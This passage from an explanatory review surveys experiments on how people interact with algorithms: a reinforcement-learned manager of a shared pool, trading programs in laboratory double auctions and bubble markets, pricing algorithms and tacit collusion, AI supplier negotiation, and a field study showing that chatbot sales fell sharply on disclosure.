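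To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues recorded several hundred games that people had played under various mixtures of the equal and proportional rules. They trained neural networks to imitate these players, then used reinforcement learning to train a manager on the simulated players, rewarding it for the total amount the players kept. Dezfouli and colleagues had used much the same method, but with a different reward, to train programs that exploit people.

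In the first test, 640 new participants played 40 rounds in groups of four. Under the equal rule, the pool usually collapsed, and only 5% of games ended with all four players still active, compared with 30% under the halfway rule. Under the proportional rule, 60% of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players active. Under the trained manager, 65% lasted, most of them with all four. Players under the trained manager also kept about 150% more in total than those under the proportional rule, and the amounts they kept were more equal.

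The trained manager shared the pool more equally when it was full and favoured reliable contributors when it was low. It also excluded people who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. This resembles a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, since the punishment is short enough for the player to recover.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated this pattern. It mixes the equal and proportional rules, giving the equal rule a weight of (pool/200)²². When the pool is full, the weight is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. The weight falls to about 0.32 at 190 units and is close to zero at 150. This lets the pool recover before the manager gives much to those who returned little.

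In a second experiment, the simple rule and the trained manager did about equally well, and both produced more than the proportional rule. The simple rule produced the most equal earnings. Koster and colleagues then retrained the manager on the larger set of games they had collected. Players earned more under the new version than under the simple rule, but their earnings were again less equal.

Players preferred the simple rule to the retrained manager, finding it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again. But the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked, while they had told players facing the retrained manager only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may therefore have preferred the simple rule partly because it had been explained. The instructions also called each program a "manager", so the experiments provide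 little evidence about how people would respond to one presented as an AI.

The retrained manager became more effective as players gained experience. In a final experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row under either the retrained manager or the proportional rule. The total that players kept rose from the first game to the third under the manager and fell under the proportional rule.

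## Markets and commerce where people meet algorithms

Many people now deal with algorithms without knowing it. Programs trade shares, set prices in online shops and at petrol stations, and negotiate with suppliers. *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, a survey of laboratory research by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, cites an estimate that algorithms accounted for more than 70% of US share trading in 2011. In the laboratory, researchers can set the value of each trader's goods and so calculate what everyone should earn. They can rarely do this in real markets, where much of the evidence comes from companies that use or sell the programs.

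### Trading against programs

Most financial exchanges use a continuous double auction. Buyers post bids and sellers post offers whenever they like, and a trade happens as soon as a bid is at least as high as an offer. In laboratory versions, researchers tell each buyer what each unit is worth and each seller what each unit costs, and traders keep the difference between that value or cost and the price.

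For example, in an experiment from De Luca and Cliff's *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (2011), one buyer's first unit was worth 383 and one seller's first unit cost 263. The equilibrium price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers want to sell, was 323. If the two trade their first unit at that price, each earns 60. At 340, the seller earns 77 and the buyer 43. Each further unit is worth 10 less to the buyer and costs the seller 10 more, so after about six units neither gains by trading at 323.

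A trader's efficiency is their profit divided by what they would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price. It can exceed 100% if the trader gets prices better than the equilibrium price at others' expense.

Traders need little skill for such a market to work, though skill matters more for who gets the gains. Bao and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which programs made random bids and offers, avoiding only prices at which they would lose money. Together, the programs captured 99% of the possible gains.

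In *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*, Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM (2001) were the first to put people and trading programs in the same market of this kind. Each session had six people and six programs, and each group had three buyers and three sellers. Across the six sessions, the programs' efficiency averaged 102.6% and the people's averaged 87.6%, according to *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a review that De Luca and Cliff co-wrote. The IBM researchers had not expected this, because people trading only with each other had come close to 100% in earlier experiments.

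They used two kinds of program. The simpler one, ZIP, adds a profit margin to its cost when it sells and subtracts one from its valuation when it buys. A ZIP seller with a cost of 263 and a margin of 20% would ask for about 316. It raises its margin when a trade happens above its asking price and lowers its margin when others are selling for less.

The other program, a version of GD, uses recent trading to estimate how likely each price is to succeed. For a possible bid p, it counts the accepted bids and sellers' offers at p or below, then divides that count by the sum of the count and the number of rejected bids at p or above. Suppose this gives a bid of 320 a 60% chance and a bid of 335 a 90% chance. For a unit worth 383, the expected profit is 0.6 × 63 = 37.8 from the lower bid and 0.9 × 48 = 43.2 from the higher one, so the program bids 335.

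A decade later, De Luca and Cliff repeated the comparison with 54 people in nine sessions, three each with the programs ZIP, GDX and AA. GDX extends GD by also factoring in what a unit might earn later in the round. AA adjusts how much profit it will give up for a better chance of trading, and it separates brief price movements from longer trends.

| Program | Programs' efficiency | People's efficiency |
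|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 101% | 94% |
| GDX | 104% | 87% |
| AA | 108% | 87% |

All three programs earned more than people did, but people did much better against ZIP than against the other two. Only 35% of trades were between a person and a program, compared with about 50% expected from random pairing. This may be because the programs made many of the best deals with one another before people could react.

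These participants had no professional trading experience. Everyone received £20, and the two best human traders in each session won bonuses of £40 and £20, which may have encouraged people to take risks to come first. The researchers also had a stake in the programs' success. IBM's team thought such programs might be worth billions of dollars a year, and Cliff had invented ZIP, although ZIP did worst of the three in the later experiment.

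The programs do not out-earn people in every market. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Peng and others (2020) with fast and slow versions of the ZIP trading program. The fast version out-earned people only in markets with equal numbers of people and programs on each side, and people out-earned it in the other markets. People also out-earned the slow version when there were as many buyers as sellers, but the slow version did better than people when one side had market power.

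Speed alone doesn't explain these differences. In a 2013 experiment by Cartlidge and Cliff, programs that waited a tenth of a second between actions had a large advantage over people, and those that waited ten seconds had a small one, but programs that waited one second had a smaller advantage than those that waited five. A program that revises its offers too readily can move the price against itself, as Gjerstad found in 2007 when patient programs earned more than impatient ones.

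### Price bubbles and the expectation of algorithms

In some laboratory markets, people trade an asset that pays dividends, and they can also profit by reselling it. In *Bubbles in hybrid markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2018), each share paid 0, 8, 28 or 60 units of experimental money at the end of each of 15 rounds, with each amount equally likely. The average dividend was 24, so a share was worth 15 × 24 = 360 at the start and 24 less after each round. Participants in such markets know all this, yet prices usually rise far above the share's value and then crash near the end.

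Traders may misprice shares partly because they expect others to overpay. March reports an experiment by Akiyama and colleagues (2017) that compared markets of six people with markets in which one person traded with five programs. The person knew that the programs traded at the share's true value. Mispricing was about 50% lower in the markets with programs, which suggests that much of it comes from uncertainty about other traders.

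Farjam and Kirchkamp point out that this comparison changes several things at once. The programs' trades could affect prices directly, and participants knew that they were facing programs and how the programs traded. Farjam and Kirchkamp's own experiment isolated the effect of expecting that an algorithm might be present.

The researchers first asked people in a preliminary experiment how they thought an algorithm would trade, and made a word cloud from the answers. All participants in the main experiment saw this word cloud and were told that the researchers had programmed the algorithm to match it. One group was then told that their market contained only people. A second group was told that their market might contain an algorithm, although it also contained only people. A third group did trade with an algorithm, so the statement to the second group was true.

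Bubbles were clearly smaller when people thought an algorithm might be present. No algorithm traded in the markets being compared, so the difference must have come from how people behaved. The 2015 working paper on the experiment reports 72 people in 12 markets for each condition.

Participants may have expected an algorithm to trade rationally, and so had less hope of reselling at an inflated price. They may also have been less excited. Farjam and Kirchkamp cite experiments in which excited traders produced larger bubbles, and others in which people playing computer games were less aroused when their opponent was a program. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and a different word cloud might have changed the result.

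Other experiments on announcing an algorithm have had mixed results. Grossklags and Schmidt (2006) used a program that profited from inconsistent prices between related assets. They ran six sessions with people only, six with the program present but unannounced, and six with it announced. The market was most efficient when the program was announced and least efficient when it was present but unannounced. But only participants in the announced condition read anything about trading programs, and that information could itself have made them more careful. Angerer and colleagues (2019), whose work Bao and colleagues also describe, found no effect from announcing that a program might take part.

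A trading program can mislead a market even when people know it is there. Bao and colleagues report a 2009 experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz in which a program bought 10 of the 24 shares, outbidding everyone else to push up the price, and then sold them. Participants knew there was a program but not what it was doing. It distorted prices when the share's true value was low, but apparently not when the value was high, and it usually lost money.

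In ordinary auctions, too, people seem calmer when they compete with machines. Teubner and colleagues (2015) measured bidders' heart rates and skin conductance and found less arousal when the rival bidders were computers. This may not change how people bid, since bidders in Walker and colleagues' auctions bid no differently against computers than against people.

### Algorithms among human sellers

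Sellers who all keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. Competition law forbids them to agree to do this, but they may manage it without an agreement by watching one another's prices. Economists call this tacit collusion. A program that is good at getting others to cooperate could therefore harm buyers.

Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, tested this with 309 participants in markets of three firms. Each firm charged either 100 or 60. The cheapest firm sold to all 24 customers, and firms with the same lowest price shared them. This is a prisoner's dilemma with three players:

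| Prices of the other two firms | Profit from charging 100 | Profit from charging 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both 100 | 800 | 1,440 |
| One 100, one 60 | 0 | 720 |
| Both 60 | 0 | 480 |

In some markets, an algorithm set one firm's price, and a participant who made no decisions received that firm's profit. The algorithm used a version of tit-for-tat adapted to three players. It started at 100, then charged 100 again if both rivals had just done so, half the time if only one had, and never if neither had. Participants did not know this rule. Some knew whether their market had an algorithm, and others knew only that there was a 50% chance of one.

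By the third supergame, firms chose the high price more often in markets with an algorithm. These figures cover rounds 6 to 19 and include the algorithm's own choices:

| What participants knew | Three people | Two people and the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there was an algorithm | 28% | 38% |
| Only that there was a 50% chance of one | 22% | 51% |

The increase was statistically significant when the two rows were combined and for participants who were unsure, but not for those who knew. Telling participants about the algorithm had no significant effect by itself. The increase appeared only after the first supergame, so people probably needed time to learn how the algorithm responded.

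The algorithm raised profits for the whole market, but the firm that used it earned significantly less than its rivals. The algorithm sometimes kept the firm's price high after a rival had undercut it, and the firm sold nothing if that rival undercut it again. Each firm would therefore prefer a competitor to adopt the algorithm.

Participants didn't attribute the higher prices to the algorithm. Afterwards, those who had been unsure whether an algorithm was in their market earned money for judging this accurately. On average, people in all-human markets put the chance that an algorithm had been present at 58%, and people who had faced the algorithm put it at 46%. Those who had seen more failed attempts to raise prices were more likely to suspect an algorithm.

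### A pricing rule that a program learned for itself

Normann and Sternberg wrote their algorithm's rule themselves, whereas Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, let programs learn their own rules by trial and error while playing one another. Firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 customers bought from the cheapest firm if it charged no more than 4. Werner treated 1 as the competitive price, and a price of 4 gave the firms the highest joint profit.

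Werner used millions of simulations to select a program that was profitable, hard to exploit and able to recover from a price war. The program charged 4 if every firm had charged 4 or every firm had charged 1 in the previous round, and it charged 1 after almost anything else. It therefore punished a rival who undercut it, then returned to the cooperative price of 4 once every firm had charged the competitive price of 1.

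Werner recruited 313 people in 2021 for online sessions with three supergames. After each round of a supergame, there was a 95% chance of another. Participants knew which firms used the algorithm but not what rule it followed. The algorithm's profits again went to a person. Markets with only algorithms were simulations.

| Firms in the market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
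| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

In markets of two firms, replacing one person with the algorithm made no significant difference to prices, but two algorithms together charged almost the highest price customers would pay. In markets of three firms, a single algorithm seems to have lowered prices, though the evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.07). People also became better at keeping prices high. The average price in markets of three people rose from 1.57 in the first supergame to 2.40 in the third, when it no longer differed significantly from the price in markets of three algorithms.

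People's responses to the algorithm explain much of this. In a market of two firms, a person who cooperates by always charging 4 shares the customers with the algorithm and earns 120 a round. A person who undercuts the algorithm by charging 3 earns 180, but the algorithm then charges 1. If the person also charges 1, they earn 30 and the algorithm returns to 4. Repeating this cycle averages 105 a round, less than cooperating. With two algorithms and one person, cooperating earns only 80 a round because three firms share the customers. The cycle earns 180 and then 20, an average of 100, so undercutting earns more.

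Werner estimated how many people followed each strategy in the last supergame. Against one algorithm, 61% always cooperated, 29% used the undercutting cycle and 10% always charged 1. Against two algorithms, the shares were 48%, 29% and 22%. The 29% who exploited the single algorithm would have earned more by cooperating with it, and the 48% who always cooperated with two algorithms missed a profitable chance to exploit them.

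In markets with two people and one algorithm, prices stayed high only if all three charged 4 at the same time. If either person undercut, the algorithm charged 1 and did not return to 4 until both people had also charged 1. Most pairs failed to coordinate and stayed at the competitive price.

Normann and Sternberg found that having an algorithm run one of three firms raised prices. Their algorithm responded less strongly to undercutting, still charging the high price half the time when only one rival had undercut. Their participants also had an easier game to learn, because the algorithm had only one low price to respond to. Neither experiment varied these features separately, but together they show that an algorithm's effect on prices depends on its rule and on how many people have to learn it.

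### When sellers can choose the algorithm

In both of these experiments, the researchers decided which firms used an algorithm. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, gave some participants that choice. Their experiment had 300 participants and used Werner's algorithm in markets of two firms. One group always set its own prices. Another could hand all pricing to the algorithm at the start of each supergame, and a third could ask for its recommendations and override them. The researchers told participants that the algorithm could raise their profits.

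Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the condition and supergame, and adoption was higher when they could override it. In the first supergame, prices were higher where people could hand over control to the algorithm than in the other two conditions. By the fifth, prices were significantly lower in both conditions with an algorithm than in the markets with only people. Participants had undercut the algorithm or repeatedly overridden its recommendations, and fewer chose it over time.

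Two copies of this algorithm would have kept the price at 4. Simulations that assume every firm adopts such a program and leaves it alone may therefore exaggerate the danger to customers. But real firms might behave differently from students, especially if a manager can't watch every price.

Programs can also affect prices as buyers. In many market experiments that March reviewed, the buyers were computers. Human buyers sometimes refuse a high price even when they would gain from the purchase, which discourages sellers from charging so much, and replacing them with computers removes this restraint on prices.

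### Prices outside the laboratory

The best-known evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations. Werner describes a study by Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both had adopted pricing algorithms, which matches Werner's own results for two firms. On the Dutch shopping site bol.com, Hanspach and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of pricing algorithms depended on how many sellers used one.

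The studies use prices that customers actually paid, but they have no random assignment. Stations chose when to adopt the software, and adopters may have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their margins. The software is usually secret, so Assad and colleagues could not see its pricing rule. Laboratory experiments can show why margins might rise only when both stations adopt an algorithm, but they cannot show that the same mechanism operated in Germany.

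### Chatbots that negotiate and sell

Some large companies now use AI to negotiate with suppliers. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, group these systems by how much they may decide. Some only draft terms and point out risks to a human negotiator. Others, such as Maersk's, adjust prices within limits, and a person approves the deal. Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. Walmart lets AI agree to terms for restocking common, low-margin goods without human approval.

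The most widely quoted figures come from Walmart's pilot. In a 2022 article, Van Hoek and colleagues reported that a chatbot made by Pactum had approached 89 suppliers and reached agreement with 64% of them, saving Walmart 1.5% on average. Walmart employees co-wrote the article, and the company had an interest in presenting the pilot as a success.

The pilot had no control group of similar suppliers who negotiated with a person. The saving may have come simply from asking for better terms, and a human buyer might have saved more or less. Walmart's saving also does not show that the two sides together were better off, since a lower price is a loss to the supplier. Revilla and Saenz's examples show that companies find these systems useful enough to expand, but they also do not show how suppliers would have treated a human negotiator.

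In a field experiment on sales calls, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a call from either a chatbot or a human salesperson. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as experienced staff and about four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

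That is far more than the 10-point drop in cooperation when a bot identified itself in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One likely reason is that a customer can end the call, while a player in the repeated game has to keep playing and can learn that the bot cooperates. Because customers were randomly assigned, it is clear that disclosure caused the fall in sales. But the experiment covered one company and one kind of product, and it took place before most people had talked to an LLM. Customers who now use chatbots every day may react less strongly.
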